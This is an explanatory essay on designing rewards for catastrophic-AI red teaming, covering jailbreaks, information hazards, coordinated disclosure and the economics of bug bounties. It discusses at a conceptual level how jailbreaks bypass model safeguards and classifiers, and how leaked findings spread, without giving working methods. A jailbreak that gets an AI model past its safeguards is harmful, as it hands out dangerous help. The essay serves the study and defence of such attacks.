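# Designing incentives so catastrophic-AI red teaming surfaces risks without spreading them

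## What red teamers find and how a finding can do harm

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm on behalf of people who want it safe. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. AI developers red-team their models with their own staff and with outsiders, including scientists who know a dangerous field, security specialists, academic groups and sometimes members of the public who answer an open call. OpenAI has used outsiders since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the company's reasons: outsiders discover new risks, stress-test safeguards, supply expert knowledge and offer a judgement independent of the company.

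Catastrophic-AI red teamers look for risks of mass harm. They ask whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carry out a large-scale cyberattack, or act outside its operators' control. Some are employees or contractors. Others work for academic credit or for a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws to the organisation that can fix them.

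A reward for red-teaming findings pays for knowledge of how AI systems fail, and much of that knowledge is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Ahmad and colleagues list this among the risks of red teaming, noting that exposing a little-known jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) can speed up misuse.

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that they test for this ability to learn what a model can do before they release it and to give defenders time to act. Defenders did get time, but the two companies now have to guard what they found. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept the methods to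 themselves. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they defend the practice on the grounds that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument is persuasive where adversaries are close to the same discoveries but less so where nobody else was looking, and it does not settle how to reward the people who search.

### Four kinds of finding

Organisations that handle AI findings already have ways of sorting them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for reporting AI flaws, separates incidents, where harm has already happened, from hazards, where conditions exist that may lead to harm. *FMF Information Sharing*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists what member companies tell one another about: vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats to the models themselves, and capabilities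 of concern. For the design of rewards, it matters more who can repair the problem and what gets out if the finding spreads. These two questions divide findings into four kinds.

The most familiar kind of finding is a jailbreak, a method for bypassing a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns. A universal jailbreak gets past these layers across a wide range of harmful requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the hazard, meaning the harmful outcome, from the attack, meaning the mechanism that causes it, and notes that one attack can serve every hazard. Universal jailbreaks are worse because anyone who learns one can choose which harm to pursue. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix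 It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), the model's developer is the party who can fix a jailbreak, and usually can once it hears of it. Until then, a leaked method gives people access to whatever the model knows, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful one on social media. After the fix, the method loses much of its value, at least against that model.

A developer can fix a jailbreak, perhaps within days, but not the harmful content already obtained with it. If a finder, the person or team that makes the discovery, gets a model to write accurate instructions for something dangerous, those instructions stay accurate after the fix, and people can only delete copies and limit who reads them. How much a leak matters depends on uplift, the amount the text adds to what an attacker could already do, which may be close to nothing for a passage that paraphrases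 a library book.

Such text is also the finder's evidence, because a reviewer has to see the output to know whether a jailbreak produced real help or confident nonsense. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the same conflict in tests that developers run on their own models, where full transcripts let outside evaluators verify results and spot bad methods but may also reveal hazardous information. It proposes remedies including redacting sensitive details that the results do not depend on and restricting who sees the riskiest reports. A bounty that demands complete proof pays people to produce the hazardous text, which is the only part of the finding that a patch cannot make harmless.

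A demonstrated capability is evidence that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone had to get past a safeguard. Sometimes the developer can deal with it alone. When red teamers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice, OpenAI used their data to build safeguards and tests against this, as Ahmad and colleagues recount. The cryptographic findings are harder to deal with because the weakness lies in mathematics that other people's systems rely on. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to their own models, but the operators of those systems have to move to newer standards to fix the weakness. The two companies had expected their own move to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

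A capability finding mostly leaks the fact that a model can do something. Keeping the model private helps only for a limited time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the leading closed models less than a year ahead, on prominent benchmarks, of the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download. A capability that one developer withholds today will probably appear before long in an open-weight model, where no developer can withhold it.

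The remaining kind of finding is a catastrophe scenario, a description of how an AI system could contribute to mass harm, with or without a working demonstration. Some prizes pay for these directly. For example, an essay might describe what happens if most hospitals in a country depend on one model to decide which patients to see first, and it fails everywhere on the same morning. The developer could make the model more reliable, the hospitals could keep a paper backup, and a regulator could require one, but none of them could solve the problem alone. Fixing it might take years, and for some scenarios nobody knows what a fix would look like. If the essay spreads, so does nearly all of the finding. A finder can announce a jailbreak without revealing the prompt, but a scenario's author can hold back much less and still have something to show.

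One submission often mixes these kinds. A jailbreak report may include a transcript that shows an ability nobody suspected. The developer needs the method, while a government may only need to know about the ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes voluntary briefings of roughly this sort, in which a developer tells an agency about a novel capability, an emerging threat model or early red-team results, and the two agree on what is useful to share.

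### Information hazards

This risk is usually called an information hazard, a term from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. That definition covers almost anything, so RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, concentrates on a narrower class. Its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) uses the term "information hazard of concern" for information that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. The modification test also works well for AI. An attacker can use a working prompt as it is, but one who learns only that a certain model has a weakness still has most of the work to do.

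Three of Bostrom's types of information hazard cover most of what red teamers produce. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the four-digit code to the office biscuit cupboard. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which is enough to do harm without the details. If a colleague remarks that the café gives a free coffee for every new account, rather than every new customer, everyone in earshot can work out how to get more free coffee. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something people could already see, such as when a note on the fridge asks staff not to touch the cake on the top shelf.

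Jailbreak prompts and harmful text are mainly data hazards. Capabilities and scenarios are mainly idea hazards, and Bostrom observes that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to try to repeat it. The December announcement about cryptography is a mild example. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods, but every capable codebreaker now knows there is something to find and that the newer standards are the wrong place to look. Presumably the companies judged that operators would not hurry unless they were told why.

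Attention hazards are the most awkward for red teamers, because their job is to direct attention. Bostrom argues that an adversary faces a vast search through possible ways of doing harm, and that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to that adversary. A bounty program has to rank findings by severity to decide what to pay, and that ranking is the kind of conclusion Bostrom describes, even if every finding in it is already public.

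Secrecy can also do harm, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. Bostrom does not try to measure how common or serious any of these harms are. In his words, "one likes to believe" that investigating a risk does more good than harm.

### The ordinary life of a software flaw

Software security has faced this conflict for decades, and many proposals for AI borrow from it. Suppose a finder discovers a flaw in a web browser and reports it privately to the developer. The developer checks the report, ranks it against other reports, then writes and tests a fix, called a patch. The two then publish the flaw and its fix, and users install the patch. This process of telling the developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline is called coordinated disclosure. The period of silence is called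 the embargo, and finders and developers have argued at length over how long it should last.

The *CERT Guide to CVD* gives the reason for this order. It was published by CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such cases since 1988. Knowledge of a flaw can add to an adversary's advantage if the people running the software can't act on it. The process still leaves a gap, because CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* puts installation last, after publication. Many people need that order, since the public notice is what prompts them to install the patch. Attackers read the notice too, and target people who haven't yet installed it.

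Several parties have a stake in what happens after someone finds a software flaw. The finder may want money, credit or simply a safer browser. The developer wants time to fix the flaw and often wants to keep it quiet. A coordinator such as CERT/CC helps when a flaw affects several developers. Governments have mixed interests. They warn the public and defend their own networks, but the US government, for example, decides case by case whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for use against adversaries. Exploit brokers buy undisclosed flaws and resell them, often to governments that want to use them this way. Attackers want to learn of the flaw before a patch exists. CERT/CC does not expect these parties to share the same values, and has found that rewarding good behaviour usually works better than trying to punish bad behaviour.

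### Where AI findings differ

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute thought that new bug bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic could help in the same way that disclosure makes ordinary software more secure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. AI is easier to fix than ordinary software in one respect, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update.

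Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that flaws in AI systems often transfer to similar systems, which makes it riskier to reveal them before they are fixed. A browser flaw, by contrast, usually affects one developer's product, unless it is in code that many products share. Suppose a finder reports a jailbreak to one AI developer, which fixes it in a week and agrees to publication. Readers can now try it on the models of every competitor that never received the report. (A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of request, whereas Longpre and colleagues call a flaw universal if it can affect many systems. A jailbreak may be universal in either sense or both.) Besides developers, Longpre and Appel would notify data providers, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. They note that products often contain a general-purpose model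 without the public's knowledge, which makes it hard to list everyone who should be told.

Fixes are also less definite. A programmer can often correct a bug by changing the faulty lines, but a language model has no such lines, so its developer retrains it or adjusts the filters around it and then tests whether that helped. Google has said that repairing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, arguing that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Part of the disagreement seems to be over what counts as a fix. Blocking the reported method and its close variants can be quick, but making a model resist methods that nobody has reported yet takes longer.

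The law firm Burges Salmon describes two sets of government tests on OpenAI's products that fall at different points on this range. In one, testers found two flaws that let an attacker take over a user's session. These are close to ordinary software bugs, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In the other, repeated testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards revealed more than a dozen weaknesses and led to changes in the product, policy enforcement and classifier training.

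A developer can also appear to have fixed more than it has. Maple and colleagues warn that developers may tune a system against known test examples without making it more robust in general, or train it to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Publishing a finding after the fix is therefore less safe for an AI system than for a browser.

With open-weight models, there may be no point at which a fix makes a finding safe to publish. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can copy and modify them and remove the safeguards fairly easily. The developer can issue a better version, but the old copies remain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the resulting spread of risk international and irreversible. A private report still helps the developer with its next model but does little for people exposed to the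 current one, and an embargo that ends with publication will give attackers a working method. Maple and colleagues, whose benchmark covers only open-weight models, treated each decision about what to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical outcome. They also asked whether a detail merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs.

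Coordinated disclosure suits scenarios least well. It requires the finder to keep quiet for a while so that the developer can fix the problem. If no fix exists, or if it has to be made by thousands of organisations that have never heard of the problem, silence protects nobody for very long, and publication may be the only way to get a defence started. A finder who reported the hospital scenario to the model's developer and then observed a long embargo would be following good practice for a browser bug, but the hospitals would still have no paper backup during that time.

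## The finder's choice: report, sell, publish or keep quiet

Coordinated disclosure only works if the finder cooperates. Someone who has found a flaw can also sell it, publish it or tell nobody, and the developer may never learn of it. Rewards affect this decision and the earlier one of whether to look for flaws. A small model of both decisions shows how a higher bounty can do good or harm.

### What a finding is worth to the finder

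A finder who reports a working jailbreak gets a payment and some credit, but may have to wait months for an answer, accept secrecy terms and run some risk of a lawsuit or a closed account. Selling it brings the buyer's price multiplied by the chance of being paid, minus the legal and moral downsides of supplying someone who may use the jailbreak. Publishing it brings reputation, with similar downsides. Keeping quiet brings nothing. The dollar values in this table are invented.

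| Option | Payoff to the finder | Invented numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | bounty + credit − delay − secrecy terms − legal risk | 5,000 + 3,000 − 1,000 − 2,000 − 1,000 | $4,000 |
| Sell | price × chance of payment − legal and moral cost | 40,000 × 0.4 − 10,000 | $6,000 |
| Publish | reputation − legal and moral cost | 6,000 − 4,000 | $2,000 |
| Keep quiet | nothing | 0 | $0 |

This finder sells, but the developer could change that by raising the bounty to just over $7,000, less than a fifth of the buyer's price. Alternatively, it could keep the bounty unchanged, drop the secrecy terms and offer a safe harbour (a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow stated rules). If that removed the legal risk entirely, reporting would be worth $7,000 and the finder would report. A developer only has to match what the buyer's price is worth to the seller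 after allowing for the trouble of collecting it.

Selling a software flaw can be considerable trouble. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, Miller (2007) drew on his own two attempts, one of which went fairly well. He cites a broker who said that a sale to a high-end buyer typically takes one to two months, and sometimes more than four. During that time, a patch or someone else's announcement can make the flaw worthless without warning.

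Moral objections vary more from person to person. *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, an essay by HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other organizations, concedes that buyers who want to attack can outspend buyers who want to defend. It adds that even people who sell to governments often choose which side to supply, though the other side might pay more. Finders like these would refuse some sales at any price.

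### Where to search

Before deciding what to do with a finding, the finder has to pick a target to search. In the model, the value of searching a target is the chance of finding something times the best of the four payoffs, minus the cost of the search. The finder picks the target with the highest value, or does something else if every value is negative.

Suppose a second finder would never sell or publish. A weekend spent on a certain model has a one in five chance of success and costs this person $1,000 in lost time. With the $5,000 bounty, reporting a success is worth $4,000, so the weekend has an expected value of $800. That is less than the lost time, so the finder doesn't do the work. Raising the bounty to $9,000 increases the expected value to $1,600, which is enough to make the work worthwhile.

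The same increase has therefore diverted a finding, because the first finder now reports a jailbreak that would have gone to a buyer. It has also induced a search that has a one in five chance of producing a jailbreak nobody had before. A bigger reward can also pull people from one target to another, as *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found among Google's veteran bounty hunters. This works like induced search for the target they move to.

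*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in *Management Science*, formally models the same split. In its model, a firm and a crowd of hackers race to find a single flaw, and the hackers differ in how much they could gain by misusing it. A bounty sorts them into three groups. Those with little to gain from misuse search only because of the bounty. Those with more to gain would have attacked without it, but now prefer to report. Those with the most to gain still attack, because misuse is worth more to them than the bounty.

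The firm would like to pay only the would-be attackers whom a reward could win over, but it can't identify them, so it offers everyone the same reward. If the bounty attracts many people who never posed a threat, a reward big enough to win over would-be attackers becomes too expensive, and the firm sets it lower than it otherwise would. The paper offers this as an explanation for hackers' complaints about low pay. It notes that Uber once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, when the highest reward on its public list was $10,000.

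One way around the problem is to pay different amounts for different work. Apple, for example, has capped rewards at half the maximum for reports that include a basic proof of concept instead of a working exploit. The paper suggests this deters large numbers of people who would otherwise take part for the money.

In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, induced searches can cost the firm money but never make it less secure. This result depends on the firm fixing a flaw as soon as it hears of it and on reports not leaking, and neither is a safe assumption for AI findings.

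### When a higher bounty does more good than harm

Once leaks are possible, a higher bounty produces a net gain only if the harm avoided on diverted findings, plus the value of fixes, exceeds the expected leakage from induced findings:

*D* × *a* + *I* × *f* × *v* > *I* × *k* × *H*

*D* is the number of diverted findings and *a* is the harm avoided on each. *I* is the number of induced findings, *f* is the share of them that the developer fixes, and *v* is the value of a fix. On the right, *k* is the share of induced findings that leak and *H* is the harm from each leak. A finding leaks when it reaches someone who will misuse it. For example, someone might break into the developer's records, or a broker might make a better offer to a finder whom the bounty attracted. The bounty doesn't appear because it only moves money from the developer to the finder. A fuller version would also count everyone's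 time on the right-hand side.

Suppose a developer triples its bounty for universal jailbreaks and gets 44 more reports in a year. The numbers are again invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. Four of the reports come from people who would otherwise have sold or published their findings, and each of these avoids 10 units of harm. The other 40 come from searches induced by the larger bounty. The developer fixes half of these 40, and each fix avoids 3 units of harm. Five per cent of the 40 leak, and each leak causes 30 units of harm. The first row of the table gives the result, and each later row changes one assumption.

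| Case | Harm avoided by diversion | Value of fixes | Leakage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 40 | 60 | 60 | +40 |
| 10% leak instead of 5% | 40 | 60 | 120 | −20 |
| Developer fixes 10% instead of 50% | 40 | 12 | 60 | −8 |
| 40 reports diverted and 4 induced | 400 | 6 | 6 | +400 |

The bounty's net benefit turns negative when more than about one in twelve of the findings it induces are leaked, or when the developer fixes fewer than one in six. For an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, the fix rate may be close to zero, and the same bounty would then lose 20 units. In practice the two rates are linked, because a leaked jailbreak does most of its damage before the fix. A slow developer therefore gets less benefit from its fixes and more harm from its leaks.

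The last row shows a problem for anyone running a bounty. The developer receives 44 extra reports in both the first case and the last, but the net gain is ten times larger when most of them are diverted. An ordinary report doesn't show whether it was diverted or came from induced search, and a finder who was about to sell has little reason to mention it. A program may therefore count a rise in submissions as a success when most of them came from induced search.

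Very large bounties could also mean that fewer flaws get fixed. HackerOne argues that if defenders openly paid six-figure sums for individual flaws, developers and testers would leave their salaried jobs to hunt for them, and nobody would be left to fix them. It says buyers who want to attack already pay such sums without this effect because much of their market is secret and attracts fewer people than a public bounty would. The essay concludes that makers of mature software should also pay for tools that help defenders find flaws, especially those attackers already hold. An AI developer might similarly reward better automated tests, though these would also help attackers if they leaked.

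### The race against attackers

The value of a fix depends on whether someone hostile would have found the same flaw. If nobody would have, the fix prevents nothing and the search has only created information that could leak. Economists usually treat this as a race between defenders and attackers to find the flaw.

Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, give the simplest version. A well-meaning finder and an attacker search for the same flaw during a product's life. *F* is the finder's chance of discovering it in that time and *A* is the attacker's, and each one's discovery is equally likely to come at any moment. The finder gets there first with probability *F* × (1 − *A*/2), because on average half of the attacker's chance of discovery falls before the finder's discovery. With *F* at 60 per cent and *A* at 40 per cent, the finder is first 48 per cent of the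 time and the attacker 28 per cent, and otherwise the flaw stays hidden. If a bounty raises *F* to 80 per cent, the attacker's chance of being first falls to 24 per cent. The attacker then has less to gain from searching and searches less, which lowers that chance further.

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, separate the searchers by skill and motive. Experts can find severe flaws, non-experts look only for minor ones, and malicious hackers look only for severe ones because minor ones don't pay. The software company moves first, choosing a release date and two bounties, one for each severity. Everyone else then decides how hard to search. When experts concentrate on severe flaws, each one's effort is:

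*K* × (*r* + *p*) / (*N* × *c*)

*K* is the chance that a severe flaw survived testing, *r* the value of reputation, *p* the bounty, *N* the total number of experts and malicious hackers, and *c* a measure of how costly effort is. The formula for a malicious hacker replaces *r* + *p* with the illegal gain and *c* with the hacker's own cost of effort. An expert has better odds than a malicious hacker only if the expert's ratio of reward to cost is higher.

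This formula adds credit and cash together, so a company that gives more credit can pay less. If AI tools make searching easier for malicious hackers than for experts, the best bounty for a severe flaw rises. Each searcher also tries less hard as *N* grows and the search becomes more crowded. In an invitation-only program, the company does best to invite fewer experts than the number of attackers it expects. The model leaves out leaks, which would be another reason to invite fewer experts.

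Gal-Or and colleagues fix each hacker's motive at the start, so their model leaves out people who might report or sell depending on the offer. The bounty works only by helping honest experts find flaws before malicious hackers do, which in the terms used above is induced effort without diversion. This seems reasonable for scientists whom a developer invites to test for biological risks, since few of them would ever sell, but less so for an anonymous crowd looking for jailbreaks.

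The models also differ on how attackers respond to a bounty. In Kannan and Telang's model, attackers search less. In the main version of Gal-Or and colleagues' model, they search exactly as hard as before, whatever the bounty. In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, they may search harder than they would without a program, because the firm searches less itself once outsiders are helping, and attackers then expect a better chance of success. Security still improves overall in that model, since the firm never cuts back enough to cancel the benefit.

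Firms may also cut back on security work before release. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2025), in a conference version of *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, wrote that bounties "perversely lead vendors to release less secure software", because a company that expects private reports has less to fear from leaving flaws in. The 2026 journal version presents earlier release more cautiously, as a result that holds under the model's conditions and whose practical relevance depends on whether the company can check reports and install fixes quickly. The net-gain condition above omits this loss of security, which could be large for a developer that uses a bounty in place of its own testing.

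A bounty program's rules can also drive away good finders. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) extends the model of Gal-Or and colleagues to cover deposits, demands for proof and other measures that platforms adopted against a flood of poor AI-generated reports. These measures burden honest researchers but not attackers, who never submit anything. In the main numerical example, stricter rules shrink the pool of experts from about 26 to 9. Each remaining expert searches harder and is more often the first to find a flaw, so a platform that tracks success per researcher would see its figures improve while total coverage fell. The company still benefits if reports are expensive enough to review, at least when it leaves its bounty unchanged. The model contains no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of such rules.

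Oyama and colleagues also question how much attackers and bounty hunters are racing to find the same flaws, citing evidence that the two groups tend to look for different ones, using different techniques. The less their searches overlap, the less a fix is worth, and the more the case for a bounty depends on diversion.

### Selling something the buyer hasn't seen

The first finder had only a 40 per cent chance of getting the buyer's money. Such sales are difficult partly because of the economist Kenneth Arrow's information paradox. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay.

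Miller describes what this meant for someone selling a software flaw. A demonstration on the seller's computer proves little because the seller may have rigged it, but one on the buyer's computer lets the buyer record how the attack works. Even a vague description can reveal the flaw. If the seller names the first version of a program that has it, the buyer can look at what changed in that version. Miller suggests the two meet in person. The buyer installs the software from its own discs on the seller's machine, and the seller attacks it over a cable and then takes the machine home. He admits this is slow and expensive, and that a seller with doctored hardware could still cheat.

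Buyers have a similar problem after the sale. A seller who promises exclusive rights still knows the secret and can sell it again, which the buyer would find very hard to prove. If a buyer takes the information without paying, the seller's only recourse is to threaten to publish it, which would make it worthless. Miller compares this to mutually assured destruction.

The paradox is worse for some AI findings. Anyone who demonstrates a jailbreak on a hosted model sends the prompt through the developer's own servers, so the developer may have a copy before the finder and developer have discussed a price. A catastrophe scenario is even harder to sell because its author can withhold little of it.

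A trusted intermediary can get round this. It assesses the finding before paying, and the finder trusts it to pay because it wants to stay in business. According to Miller, the established buying programs of the time insisted on seeing everything before they made an offer. Many researchers accepted this, even though other buyers might have paid far more, because the programs were quick and relatively safe. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs*, a policy paper, similarly favors bounty platforms over government purchases of flaws because the platforms are easy to join and give both sides some assurance.

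Miller lists five kinds of market distinguished by Rainer Böhme, who studies the economics of security: rewards for bugs, auctions of bugs, brokers, insurance against cyberattacks, and exploit derivatives. An exploit derivative is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a certain security event happens. A finder could buy these contracts, publish the flaw and collect, without having to persuade a buyer that the flaw was real. This avoids Arrow's paradox, but it would also pay people to make dangerous findings public, which rules it out for most of the findings discussed here.

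An intermediary solves the finder's problem only if it handles what it learns responsibly. Kannan and Telang compare a commercial intermediary, which pays finders and sells warnings to subscribers, with a public coordinator like CERT/CC, which pays finders nothing and warns everybody for free. They find that an unregulated commercial intermediary almost always leaves software users worse off than the public coordinator does, because it profits from leaks. Once its own subscribers are protected, leaking the flaw exposes everyone else to attack, which lets it charge more for a subscription. Across most of the model's range, users are worse off with the commercial intermediary even if nobody reports to the public coordinator. The coordinator has no effect in that case, so users would be better off with no market at all.

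If a rule forbids leaks, the commercial intermediary does better than the unpaid coordinator only when few people would report for free. When many would, the subscription fee outweighs the benefit of the extra findings. The best arrangement in the model is a publicly funded coordinator that pays finders and warns everyone at no charge. The ideal payment to finders falls as voluntary reports become more common, eventually to zero.

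Kannan and Telang assume a single dominant intermediary and particular formulas for costs and losses, and they note that nobody had yet tested the model against data. The incentive to leak doesn't seem to depend much on those details. A company that bought jailbreaks and sold filters against them to some AI developers would likewise profit when the others were attacked. The case for warning everyone applies less well to AI. Kannan and Telang's software users can protect themselves once warned, but most users of an AI model can't defend against a jailbreak and could only use it. A public coordinator for AI would have to pay finders but send the details only to developers and others who could act on them.

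## How payment changes what researchers look for

In July 2024, Google more than tripled the top reward in its main bug bounty program, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards in the program had hardly changed since 2013, and Google did not raise them for its least important sites and apps. Because the increase was large and happened on a known date, with records from before and after, it provides unusually good evidence of how money affects bug finders. Wang and colleagues at Google Research used it to measure what changed.

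### Google's pay rise

Wang and colleagues counted bugs rather than reports, because most reports to Google contain no bug and several may describe the same one. Between January 2023 and December 2024 the program received 957 distinct security bugs from 487 researchers. They compared it with two other Google programs, one for abuse of its services and one for open-source software, which had offered similar rewards since 2022. These received 367 bugs from 199 researchers. They left out bugs from grants and in-person events, which Google often aimed at its best researchers.

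Wang and colleagues then ran four tests for a change in July 2024. The simplest compared monthly averages before and after, and showed a rise of about 13 bugs a month, from roughly 37. Another fitted a trend line to each period and measured the jump between the lines in July. It also gave a rise of 13, but with a margin of error that ran from a small fall to a rise of almost 29. Since bugs can take months to find, they also checked whether the trend became steeper. It did, though chance could plausibly explain that. Finally, a Chow test showed that two separate trend lines fit the data better than one. The comparison programs showed no significant change.

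The paper's main measure is the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in findings for each one per cent change in the reward. For all bugs it was 0.206, so doubling the average payment would bring in about a fifth more bugs. For some valuable kinds of bug it was far higher. The table shows approximate counts converted from the paper's monthly averages, and a bug can belong to more than one kind.

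| Kind of bug | 18 months before | 6 months after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | about 660 | about 300 | 0.206 (0.088 to 0.451) |
| Top tier (most sensitive targets) | 6 | 20 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 27 | 34 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| High or critical severity | about 190 | about 95 | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65) |

The elasticity estimate of 7.24 rests on 26 bugs. Wang and colleagues report that the rate of top-tier bugs rose 900 per cent, from 0.33 a month before the pay rise to 3.33 after, which means six bugs in a year and a half followed by 20 in half a year. If researchers had found six more in the earlier period, the elasticity would have been about 3.2. Top-tier bugs clearly became more common, but the estimate is too uncertain to base a budget on.

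The elasticity also depends on how one measures the reward. Wang and colleagues used the average amount Google paid, which for top-tier bugs rose 124 per cent, from about $7,400 to $16,600. Dividing by the rise in the advertised maximum instead would give an elasticity of about 4. Average payments can also change for reasons unrelated to posted rewards. In the comparison programs, they rose 76 per cent while posted rewards stayed much the same, presumably because the mix of bugs changed.

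Google also redrew the table's columns when it raised the rewards. The top column used to cover applications that could let someone take over a Google account, and now covers a set of "Tier 0" domains and anything with global impact. Some of the jump might come from how reviewers sorted the bugs. That might also explain why top-tier bugs became ten times as frequent while the next tier, which has the same maximum reward of $101,010, showed no clear increase. But the new columns can't easily explain why high-merit bugs, which reviewers mark for the quality of the report, became almost four times as frequent.

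In October 2024, Google launched a separate bounty program for its cloud products, with similar rewards and fresh publicity. Wang and colleagues counted the two programs as one, then repeated the analysis without any cloud bugs, which left 500 bugs from 266 researchers. The rise in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained, but the overall rise disappeared. They can't tell whether the cloud launch explains this, because a large grant was drawing top researchers away from the rest of the program at the time. There is therefore better evidence that higher pay changes which bugs people find than that it increases the number they find.

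### Who found the extra bugs

Wang and colleagues define veterans as people who had submitted to the program before the pay rise. After the rise, veterans found fewer bugs in total, as usually happens when some leave or run out of ideas, but more top-tier and high-merit bugs.

Newcomers contributed much of the growth in the overall count, although about as many people as before submitted for the first time each month. Most never found a bug, but a small group accounted for the increase by each finding several in their first six months. They may have had more experience than earlier newcomers, worked harder because the pay was better, or come over from other companies' programs. Wang and colleagues had no data to separate these explanations.

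Bounty hunters may come in two types. Incidental researchers stumble on a bug while using a Google product for something else. They need enough money to make writing it up worthwhile, but more than that makes little difference. Professionals hunt for income, so they compare rewards when deciding where to spend the next month.

These findings don't show that Google diverted bugs from buyers who wanted to use them, because finders who switch to a better-paid target or leave a rival's program are doing induced search. Some of the 20 top-tier bugs might otherwise have gone to exploit brokers, whose offers Wang and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude higher. The study's data can't show how many, or whether Google's own engineers would have found the same bugs.

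### Why the average finder hardly responds

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated how the number of valid reports a HackerOne program receives each month varies with its typical bounty, controlling for factors such as the program's age and how quickly the company resolves reports. Their data cover more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020, including reports to invitation-only programs. In their model, doubling the bounty brings in about half an extra report a month. The median program receives four, and the estimated elasticity is between 0.1 and 0.2. They conclude that hackers mostly care about other things, such as experience and reputation, and that companies with little money can still run useful programs.

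This is close to Google's overall figure and nowhere near 7.24, but both results can be true because Sridhar and Ng did not measure severity. If a program doubled its bounty and received the same number of reports, but better ones, their method would show no response. They think their estimate is probably too low for this reason. HackerOne's program managers told them that beginners respond little to price, while the best hackers, who have plenty of other options, respond more. The top 7 per cent of hackers supplied nearly 40 per cent of valid reports, so a simple count still mostly reflects everyone else.

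The sums were also very different. The median bounty in Sridhar and Ng's data was $367, and doubling that might not compensate a researcher for the time it takes to learn a new company's systems, while an extra $70,000 for a single bug could change their plans for the year.

Part of the gap within Google's own data comes from researchers switching between tiers. Higher rewards in the top tier can draw researchers from the lower tiers without changing the total number of bugs found.

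Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than otherwise similar companies in most other industries. Diversion might explain the gap. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had suggested that hackers are more willing to report a flaw when criminals would pay little for it, and access to a bank account sells for more than a social media login. But banks may simply have better security, and the estimate is uncertain, so the result is at most weak evidence of diversion.

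### New targets and crowded ones

Researchers also move when there is something new to search. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on HackerOne and found that discoveries usually peak within weeks of a launch and then decline. Programs pay more for later bugs, but not enough to make up for the difficulty of finding them. For a researcher who stays with one program, the expected payoff at the tenth bug is about a third of the payoff at the first. For one who moves between programs, it is about 50% higher.

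In Maillart and colleagues' regressions, each new launch reduced existing programs' reports by a little over one that month. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect, and objected that companies may launch programs because existing ones are receiving lots of reports. That is a reasonable concern, but it would tend to hide a loss of researchers rather than create the appearance of one. The results more likely differ because the two datasets covered different kinds of launches. In Maillart and colleagues' data, a new program appeared about every two months, and anyone could join it. Sridhar and Ng counted launches across the whole platform, where most programs were by invitation, so one more launch mattered much less to the typical researcher.

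Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new people instead of keeping the old ones, since each person soon exhausts what their particular skills can find. They also suggest raising rewards temporarily when a product changes a lot. An AI developer could do the same when it releases a new model.

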